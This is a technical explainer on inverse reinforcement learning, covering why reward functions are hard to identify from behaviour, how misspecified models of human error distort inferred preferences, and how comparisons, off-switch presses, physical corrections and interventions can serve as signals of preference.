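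In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this change, called potential shaping, preserves optimal policies, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may make the resulting policy suboptimal.

In the walk to the station, with γ = 0.9, arriving was worth 10 and each block of park 0.5, so the park route was worth 8.645 and the road 8.1. Suppose the park gate, one block from the office, has a potential of −2 and everywhere else has 0. The reward for the block leading to the gate falls by 1.8 to −1.3, and the reward for the next block rises by 2 to 2.5. Discounting reduces that gain to 1.8, which cancels the loss, so the park route is still worth 8.645. Under the altered rewards, the walker dislikes going to the gate and strongly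 likes leaving it, but she takes the same route.

For a person who follows the soft Bellman equation, Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the reward functions that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observed behaviour does not restrict v. It shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the action itself rather than from what it leads to. Economists reached a version of this result earlier, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

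Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. At the first junction, this gives the quiet street a reward of −0.6 and the noisy one −2.6. The function fits her behaviour perfectly because it just restates her habits, but it doesn't represent any desire to reach the station.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose judging ambiguity by how the reward function will be used. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use.

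The scale of the rewards does not affect which route is best, in this city or any other. If the rewards are doubled, so that arriving is worth 20 and a block of park is worth 1, the park route yields 17.29 and the road 16.2, so the park is still better.

Potential shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy is then good enough as the reward for comparing policies. If the city closed the quiet street at the first junction, the walker would have to take the noisy one every evening. She would lose about 1.5 minutes of value per evening by her true rewards, and the logarithm of her policy gives the same figure.

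But suppose the city opens a second gate, so that the turn towards the park takes her a block further in and bypasses the old gate. The park route is now as short as the road. Under her true rewards, the park route is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 9.05 and the road is worth 8.1, so she has even more reason to go through the park. Under the altered rewards, the park route is worth −1.3 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 7.25. The program that fitted her earlier behaviour perfectly would therefore wrongly predict that shortening the park route makes her switch to the road.

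The program goes wrong because it attached the −1.8 to the turn at the office instead of to arriving at the old gate. If it had attached the penalty to the arrival, the penalty would have disappeared along with the visit to the gate. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Potential shaping in its original form, with a reward that depends on the next state, preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same γ. Rawat and Rust warn that it doesn't carry over to new environments, but they are discussing rewards that depend only on the state and action, with the old transition probabilities already averaged in.

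Letting the reward depend on the next state creates a different problem. Suppose the gate is open on nine evenings out of ten. The walker decides before she knows whether it is open, so her choice depends only on the average reward for setting out. A reward of 0.5 in either case fits her behaviour. So does a reward of 1.5 if the gate is open and −8.5 if it is locked, which also averages 0.5. If the gate is later locked half the time, the first reward still averages 0.5, but the second averages −3.5.

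Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the outcomes of some actions change, then for any choice of average rewards for those actions, there is a reward function that produces them and still fits the original behaviour perfectly. No algorithm can therefore guarantee from the original behaviour alone that its rewards will transfer, although some may do better than others in practice.

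### People who discount differently

The potentials also cancel only if the person discounts at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In this model, a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), so its weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

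Their example is someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0, with k = 1. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. People who don't foresee this change of mind will buy the membership and then not use it.

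The same behaviour fits someone with very different tastes. For this person, buying is worth 1, exercising 0 and the after-effects of exercise −2. Buying is again worth 1 in total, since this person would rather go home afterwards, and exercising after buying is again worth 0 − 2/2 = −1. The values of all the choices match, so both people would even make errors at the same rates. But if both gave the future its full weight, the first would exercise, for a total of 13, while the second would buy the membership, go home and be happy with that choice. A machine designed to help them follow through on their plans would have to know which of them it was dealing with.

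Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any environment where episodes have a fixed maximum length, every reward function a person might have has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in that person but different optimal policies for someone who discounts exponentially at rate γ. This holds unless the person's own discounting from the present to the next step equals γ, so it also applies to people who discount exponentially at some other rate.

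Potential shaping can change the behaviour of people who look only a few steps ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that over h steps the additions sum to γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the person ends up. A walker who thought only one block ahead would notice the −1.8 on the way to the gate but not the compensation that follows. The researchers therefore leave the potential out of the reward their algorithm learns.

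### Evidence from other environments

Watching the same person in a different environment can distinguish between equivalent rewards. After the second gate opens, the walker's true rewards favour the park and the altered ones favour the road. Watching the walker for a few evenings would therefore give good evidence about which rewards are right.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. They consider two people with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if the equation

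w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state, where the tilde marks the second environment. The left side is a change to the rewards that would leave behaviour in the first environment untouched, and the right side is one that would do so in the second. The condition means that no change can escape notice in both, except adding a constant.

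For example, suppose a second walker has the same tastes but is more impatient, with γ = 0.5. If β = 1, she would go through the park 41 per cent of the time under the true rewards and 24 per cent under the altered ones. To use this evidence, the observer must know both discount factors and be right that the two women share the same tastes.

The remaining constant does not change her best route if it applies at every step forever, including after she arrives. If the model only includes rewards up to the station, subtracting 1 from every block penalises longer routes. The park would then be worth 5.935 and the road 6.2, so her best route would change.

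The theorem also assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Real observers estimate them from limited records, and Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the rewards. Predicting behaviour may not require recovering the reward function fully. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that rewards will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the reward function is not fully identified.

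Observing a person's choices before a deadline can sometimes serve the same purpose as observing her in a second environment. Just before the deadline, she has little future to consider, so her choices mostly reflect immediate rewards. Her earlier choices then show how much she values what comes later. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is enough to identify the rewards, provided that each action's outcome is certain and rewards don't change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes.

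A perfect street grid fails the test because a walker who moves exactly one block at a time alternates between two sets of corners, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Adding 1 to the reward at every black corner and subtracting 1/γ at every white one changes her total by an amount that depends only on where she starts and how many moves she makes, so it doesn't affect her choices. If she can also wait at her starting corner, she no longer has to alternate. The reward function is then identifiable up to a constant, provided she can reach every corner with at least one move to spare before the deadline.

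None of these theorems helps with places she cannot reach in any of the environments. They also don't help if she has different tastes in different places or mistaken beliefs about where her actions lead.

### Settling the rest by assumption

Economists usually make up for the missing information by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that they often choose the action of doing nothing or keeping the status quo and set its reward to zero. This supplies the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined.

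Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea. The analyst chooses a reference policy, ν, and states what its average immediate reward is in each state:

Σ ν(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s), with the sum running over actions a.

Setting g to zero means that someone who followed the reference policy ν would get an average reward of zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that only one reward function then fits the observed behaviour, and the analyst can compute it from the observed policy and the transition probabilities. An anchor action is the special case in which ν always picks the same action. If the analyst has other data in which people followed a known policy and reported their rewards, the analyst can estimate g from those data.

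Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping, and for everything after it, to zero, which let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one.

A wrong anchor produces wrong rewards without worsening the fit. If an analyst fixed the reward for the block after the old gate at 2.5 when it is really 0.5, they would get exactly the altered rewards that mispredict what the walker does when the second gate opens.

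A prior in Bayesian IRL works similarly, but allows for uncertainty. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two reward functions only if they give the observed behaviour different probabilities. If an observer initially thinks the true rewards are nine times as likely as the altered ones, the odds will still be nine to one after a thousand evenings on the original streets. The prior is useful if it contains real knowledge, for example that people who walk to stations usually want to catch trains.

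A prior chosen for convenience can be badly misleading. Both of the walker's routes end at the station, so her choices don't show that she wants to get there. With a prior that favours small rewards and zeros, the program could infer a reward of 0.545, the difference between her two routes, for turning towards the park and zero for everything else. That would fit her behaviour perfectly, but if the city rebuilt the park path as a thirty-block loop, the program would still predict that she would take it.

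## Models of human error and what happens when they are wrong

Much of the ambiguity in the previous section would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the person turns preferences into choices, and in practice the observer has to guess this too. Suppose the walker takes the noisy street every evening. An observer who assumes she chooses well will conclude that she cares little about quiet. But if she takes it out of habit, her route is almost no evidence of her tastes. And if she always underestimates how much the noise will bother her, she may care about quiet a great deal.

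A machine can predict her route without answering the question, by counting how often she takes each street, but to help her it has to know which of her choices to repeat and which to correct. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in an essay on the "easy goal inference problem". He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thinks that nobody knows how such a machine could find even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

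A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a separate account of what counts as a mistake. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, which doesn't help determine what counts as a mistake. Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

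In another essay in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe more everyday errors. The observer may be mistaken about which actions are open to a person, what the person knows, or what they are planning. A program that monitors someone's keystrokes might infer that they enjoy resetting passwords, when they keep forgetting them. Similarly, if someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which they like boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model with the correct goal and a small error elsewhere could easily do worse, in which case choosing the more accurate model would mean choosing the wrong goal.

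### Splitting behaviour into planning and goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the worry. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases, and the person's policy is π = p(R). They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer still has to separate the policy into p and R.

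If the planner can be anything, so can the reward function. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Here are five ways to split the behaviour of a walker who takes the quiet street every evening:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A short walk, with quiet worth 6 minutes | Picks the best route |
| Nothing (all rewards are zero) | Takes the quiet street whatever the rewards are |
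| To do whatever she in fact does next | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever she in fact does next | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| A long walk, with quiet as bad as losing 6 minutes of it | Picks the worst route |

All five make the same predictions, in this city and any other, because the planner covers every situation she could face. Observing her in a second environment therefore doesn't distinguish between them, although it could separate rewards that differ by potential shaping.

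The last row also works when her choices are noisy. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the quiet street had a value of −8 and the noisy one −10, and she took the quiet one 73 per cent of the time. Now reverse the sign of every reward, which makes the values 8 and 10, and set β to −0.5, so that she tends to choose the worse option. The probability of the quiet street is

e^(−0.5 × 8) / (e^(−0.5 × 8) + e^(−0.5 × 10)) = 0.73.

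This extends to whole journeys if she follows the soft Bellman equation. Replacing R with −R and β with −β turns every V(s) into −V(s) and every Q(s, a) into −Q(s, a). Her choices depend only on βQ(s, a), which stays the same. But a machine that used the reversed reward to plan her route home would choose the longest, noisiest one.

Advertising is a more realistic example. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a program may infer that they like the product. It could equally infer that their tastes have not changed and that the advertisement disrupted their planning. The advertisement counts as manipulation only under the second explanation.

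### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule to pairs of planner and reward, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the walker's policy for any pair that fits her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth rows of the table come very close to this minimum. A program for "take the quiet street whatever the rewards are" consists of her policy and a line or two of extra code. The fifth row is only two minus signs longer than the first, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

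Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details and also classify them as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked about a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

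This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of human rationality. The conclusion about opposite rewards holds without it, but does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't change the result.

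### What could settle it

One reply is to rule out absurd planners. Requiring β to be positive, as ordinary IRL algorithms implicitly do, eliminates the reversed walker. Armstrong and Mindermann accept such requirements, which they call normative assumptions because they define what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions plus plenty of data will be enough, but they claim that the assumptions themselves cannot come from observing behaviour. They add that people must already share some of them, since we often agree about each other's motives.

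This reply deals with the reversed walker but does not resolve the harder cases. Suppose she takes the noisy street whenever she is tired. Even if β is positive, her choice could be a lapse or a real preference for a shorter walk on those evenings.

Asking her what she wants would help, but her answers are also behaviour. A planner that makes her walk the wrong way could also make her give the wrong answer. To believe her, we have to assume that she is mostly honest and knows what she wants. This assumption is usually sensible, although people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

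Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her very strong hand suggests that she will win, but Bob's confident manner suggests that she will lose. She stays in. She may want the money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his manner. We could tell which if we could see what information her decision procedure used. For a human brain, though, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

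Another proposal treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, which would give a principled theory of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply. They also think it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

A difference in preferences can matter even if it never affects a prediction, because a machine would help the walker and her reversed twin in opposite ways. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, contrasts this with physics, where we can use either of two theories whose predictions always agree.

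### Which errors are harmless

Even with sensible assumptions, the human model will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. They consider an observer with unlimited data who infers a person's rewards using one model of choice when the person follows another. The error is harmless if the inferred rewards have the same best policies as the true ones or, by a stricter test, rank all policies in the same order.

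An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no margin for error. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, however the remaining mistakes are distributed. Suppose quiet is worth 6 minutes to the walker, but an old habit sometimes pulls her towards the noisy street, so she takes the quiet one on only 55 per cent of evenings instead of 73. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 will infer that quiet is worth 4.4 minutes, which is too low but still enough to make the quiet street the better route. If the habit made her take the quiet street on fewer than half of evenings, the observer would wrongly conclude that the noisy street was better.

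The full ranking of policies is safe only if β is the only thing the observer has wrong. Both guarantees also apply only to the environment in which the observer watched her. If roadworks lengthened the detour from 4 minutes to 5, the quiet street would still be better for her by a minute, but the observer would recommend the noisy one.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This matters because analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It proves that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however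 small, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

Potential shaping explains how such a small error can matter. Suppose the walker's γ is 0.9 and the program assumes 0.91. Assigning the old park gate a potential of −100 lowers the reward for the block leading to the gate by 91 and raises the reward for the next block by 100. With the program's discount factor, the changes cancel, since 0.91 × 100 = 91, so the altered rewards fit her behaviour as well as the original ones. With her real discount factor, the second change is worth only 90, so the park route loses 1 point. This is more than its 0.545 advantage over the road, so a machine that planned for her with the altered rewards and the correct γ would choose the road.

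Wrong transition probabilities can cause similar errors. Suppose the program assumes the gate is open 90 per cent of the time. A bonus of 10 for finding it open and a penalty of 90 for finding it locked would then average zero. If the gate is actually open 89 per cent of the time, they average −1.

These are worst cases. A program biased towards small rewards and penalties would be unlikely to infer a penalty of 91 for walking one block. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward remains among them.

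They also proved that, for Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed choice probabilities can lead to almost the opposite ranking of policies. Such a reversal usually does little harm. For example, a walker who takes the quiet street on 50.1 per cent of evenings and one who takes it on 49.9 per cent have opposite preferences but are nearly impossible to tell apart. Unless their choices are so noisy that they hide strong preferences, both walkers are almost indifferent between the streets and would lose little from the wrong recommendation.

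### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the assumed choice probabilities differ more from the real ones. They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred parameters, θ̃, and the true ones, θ*.

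They first show that when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. This hypothetical person's biases occur at exactly the demonstrated actions, though, and real biases are unlikely to match the data so closely.

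Their main result excludes such constructions by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not lead them back to vanilla. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c is larger when changes in the reward have a clearer effect on choices. A better human model therefore gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Neither simulated biases nor a bias they derived from real players' demonstrations produced large reward errors when the human model was only slightly wrong. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates their assumption, so it doesn't always hold.

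Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true. They also point out that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible because they describe different situations. If the only unknown is how many minutes quiet is worth, a small error has only a small effect on the estimate. An observer who sees the walker take the quiet street 70 per cent of the time instead of 73 will infer 5.7 minutes instead of 6. If every block has its own unknown reward, potentials can magnify a tiny error without limit.

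### Biases that make goals easier to read

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan report that biases sometimes hinder the inference of rewards and sometimes help, provided the program knows which bias the person has. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper showed that a known bias can even make a person more informative than someone who behaves optimally. For instance, a walker who looks only one block ahead chooses by that block alone, so her choice is clearer evidence of how she values it than the choice of a far-sighted walker, who also considers everything that follows.

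Chan and colleagues then had the program assume Boltzmann rationality for everyone, in randomly generated MDPs and in a driving environment. This harmed its inferences far more than any of the biases themselves did. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. The program assumes that they saw both, so it infers that the nearby one must be nearly as good.

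A wrong assumption about which options the person had can be just as misleading. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who effectively cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both properly will learn that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite reward. Some errors about options do much less harm than others, so designers who are unsure could err in the safer direction.

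### Inferring the bias as well

Researchers can estimate the error model together with the preferences instead of fixing it in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as using Bayesian inference to identify short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting while also inferring what the person wanted. The word "ignorant" in the title refers to a second complication, that people act on incomplete information.

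Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work reduces her utility by 1, and finishing adds a reward R, which shrinks very slightly each day. Someone fully rational would do it on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. After six days, a program that assumes optimal choices plus random noise assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the program treats all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate of R returns to about where it began.

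A second program allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, and infers R, the noise and her discounting together. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring. This is a favourable test, because the program's list of possible biases includes one that explains her delay. As in the previous section's gym example, even a correct model of hyperbolic discounting may leave very different tastes equally plausible.

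Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias without such a list, from demonstrations across similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational person. Hong and colleagues summarise the conclusion as "difficult without prior knowledge", which we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Starting from rationality is a normative assumption, and it restricts the answer less as the planner moves further from it.

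### Limited attention

In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, the source of error is attention. Their driver forms a simplified picture of the road, C, containing only some of the objects on it, and then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. The probability of each picture is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + λ₁n₁(C) + λ₂n₂(C) + …)

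V(C) is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, and |C| is the number of objects the driver has to keep in mind. The count n₁(C) is the number of objects of one kind, such as ice patches, in the picture, and λ₁ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. A negative λ means the driver tends to overlook them. The observer looks for the biases that make the driver's route most likely, adding up the probabilities over all the pictures the driver might have had.

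Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases, each making 125 trips. The program recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not those about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers nearly always attended to parked cars, so a bias had little effect on their routes.

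They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that the driver likes it. They gave the IRL program the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise. Its best imitation was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the imitation mostly crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An error in the human model may therefore produce a bad fit, from which the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

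A larger test used 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The program recovered each driver's biases from 80 trips, equivalent to 12 minutes of driving. But all the drivers followed the same model of attention that the program was fitting. The program was also given the reward, meaning what the drivers wanted, so the study shows that a planner can be inferred from behaviour when the reward is known, which is easier than inferring both.

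### Limited foresight

Kim and colleagues tested their method, which allows for limited foresight, on people. They assume that a person has one reward function but plans further ahead in some situations than in others. Their algorithm, a modification of AIRL, trains several policies on the same reward. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network, the router, assigns a probability to each policy based on the current state.

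The data came from two simulators. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The researchers held back 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, and measured how often each method's most likely action was the one the person took:

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
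| One planning depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came from simply limiting foresight, while in the overtaking task, most came from letting foresight vary. Behavioural cloning still predicted individual actions best, because it is trained to do that. But when the methods controlled the pedestrian or the car for whole episodes, the new method's success rates were slightly closer to people's than cloning's were.

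Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depths with personality questionnaires. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well they played. Among drivers, more impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). That result is fragile, because repeated training runs on the same data gave only weakly consistent estimates of how much each driver's depth changed.

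The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The new method's rewards correlated with standard AIRL's at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The cruder planning model may have distorted the inferred preferences only a little, or both methods may share the same mistake. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards with each other and with people's actions, but neither comparison shows which explanation is correct.

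## Signals other than demonstrations

People also reveal what they want without performing the task themselves. They may pick one of two suggestions, push a robot's arm aside, switch the robot off or tell it to keep away from a laptop. A machine can learn a reward function from any of these signals if it has a model of how the signal depends on the reward.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a single model covers most of them. It treats each signal as a choice from a set of options, C, which the machine often has to guess. The machine also needs a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a route across a room but not a sentence or the press of a button. Boltzmann rationality then gives the probability that the person chooses option c:

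P(c | r, C) = exp(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βr(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over all options c′ in C.

Here r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for, or the average if c could stand for several behaviours. Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities gives evidence about r, as in Bayesian IRL. Demonstrations are a special case in which the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and each trajectory stands for itself.

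### A comparison and an off switch

Suppose a robot is bringing its owner coffee, which is worth 2 to her. It can drive over the rug or go round it. Going round subtracts 1 from that value because she has to wait longer. Driving over the rug subtracts 3 if she minds and 0 if she doesn't, and the robot initially treats these two cases as equally likely. Let β = 1.

First, the robot shows her both routes and asks which she prefers. The options are the routes themselves. The way round is worth 1, and the way over the rug is worth 2 if she doesn't mind and −1 if she does:

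P(way round | doesn't mind) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 1)) = 0.27

P(way round | minds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1 − 1)) = 0.88

If she picks the way round, the probability that she minds rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

Suppose that the robot never asks, and she switches it off as it heads for the rug. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing the button as choosing what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. That is worth 0 here, since no coffee arrives. Doing nothing, her only other option, stands for the route the robot was about to take. She presses the button with probability 0.12 if she doesn't mind and 0.73 if she does, so the probability that she minds rises to 86 per cent. The robot can then avoid the rug in future, as well as stopping this time.

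If the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Seeing both the comparison and the button press would make it 95 per cent sure that she minds.

### Comparisons

With a comparison, the machine knows the option set because it chose the options. But each answer provides little information. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (*Masked IRL*, 2025) point out that a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit, so learning one reward function this way often takes thousands of answers. An answer also reveals nothing about features that the two options share. Both routes deliver the coffee, so the owner's preference between them doesn't show how much she wants coffee.

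Reward models for language models are usually based on comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a neural network that scores answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices by the formula above. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the more accurate answers also tend to be longer, developers can't tell from the choices whether people valued accuracy or length. And if people can't check the facts, they may choose the answer that looks more accurate, which under the formula counts as a preference for its content.

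Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Punishment then means "worse than I expected", so the robot has to guess what the person expected in order to interpret it. If someone praised a beginner's clumsy attempt, a robot that ignored expectations would wrongly conclude that the attempt was good.

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that could choose which kind of signal to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

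### Physical corrections

Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop chooses one push from all possible pushes. The push changes the arm's position only at one moment, so the grounding function has to fill in the rest of the movement. A common method smoothly bends the whole planned path towards the corrected point and keeps its ends fixed.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, use this formula for the probability of the corrected path, ξ_H, when the robot had planned ξ_R:

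P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ is the sum of the features along a path, and θ holds their weights. The last term reflects people's tendency to avoid large corrections, which take effort. To learn from a push, the robot raises the weights of the features that the push increased and lowers the weights of those that the push decreased.

Unfortunately, one push usually changes several features. A driver who steers away from traffic cones may also move closer to a puddle, and the robot would conclude that she likes puddles. QuickLAP therefore combines the push with anything she says at the time. A language model picks out the features her remark is about, suggests a change μ in the weight of each, and reports how confident it is. For each feature,

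change in weight = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1),

where ΔΦ is the effect of the push on that feature, σ² is small if the language model is confident, and Λ is large if the remark has nothing to do with the feature.

If she says "Stay away from the cones", σ² is close to zero for cones, and the change in their weight is close to μ. If she says only "Stay away!", the language model's estimate is less certain, so the push has more influence. When a remark doesn't mention puddles, both σ² and Λ are large for them, so their weight hardly changes. In a driving simulator and a robot-arm task, QuickLAP reduced the error in the inferred rewards by over 70 per cent compared with using pushes alone or simpler ways of combining the two signals.

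### Interventions and silence

A person who supervises a self-driving car can take the wheel at any time. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that the car can learn both from the moments when she does this and from those when she doesn't. They assume that she considers some driving good enough, does nothing while the car stays within those limits and takes over as soon as it leaves them. Their algorithm gives every action in every situation a cost and adjusts the costs to meet three conditions:

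- Whatever the car did without interruption costs less than a threshold.
- Whatever it did just before she took over costs more than the threshold.
- While she is driving, her action costs less than any alternative.

The costs separate acceptable driving from unacceptable driving, but they are not a full reward function, because her silence doesn't show which of the acceptable actions she likes best.

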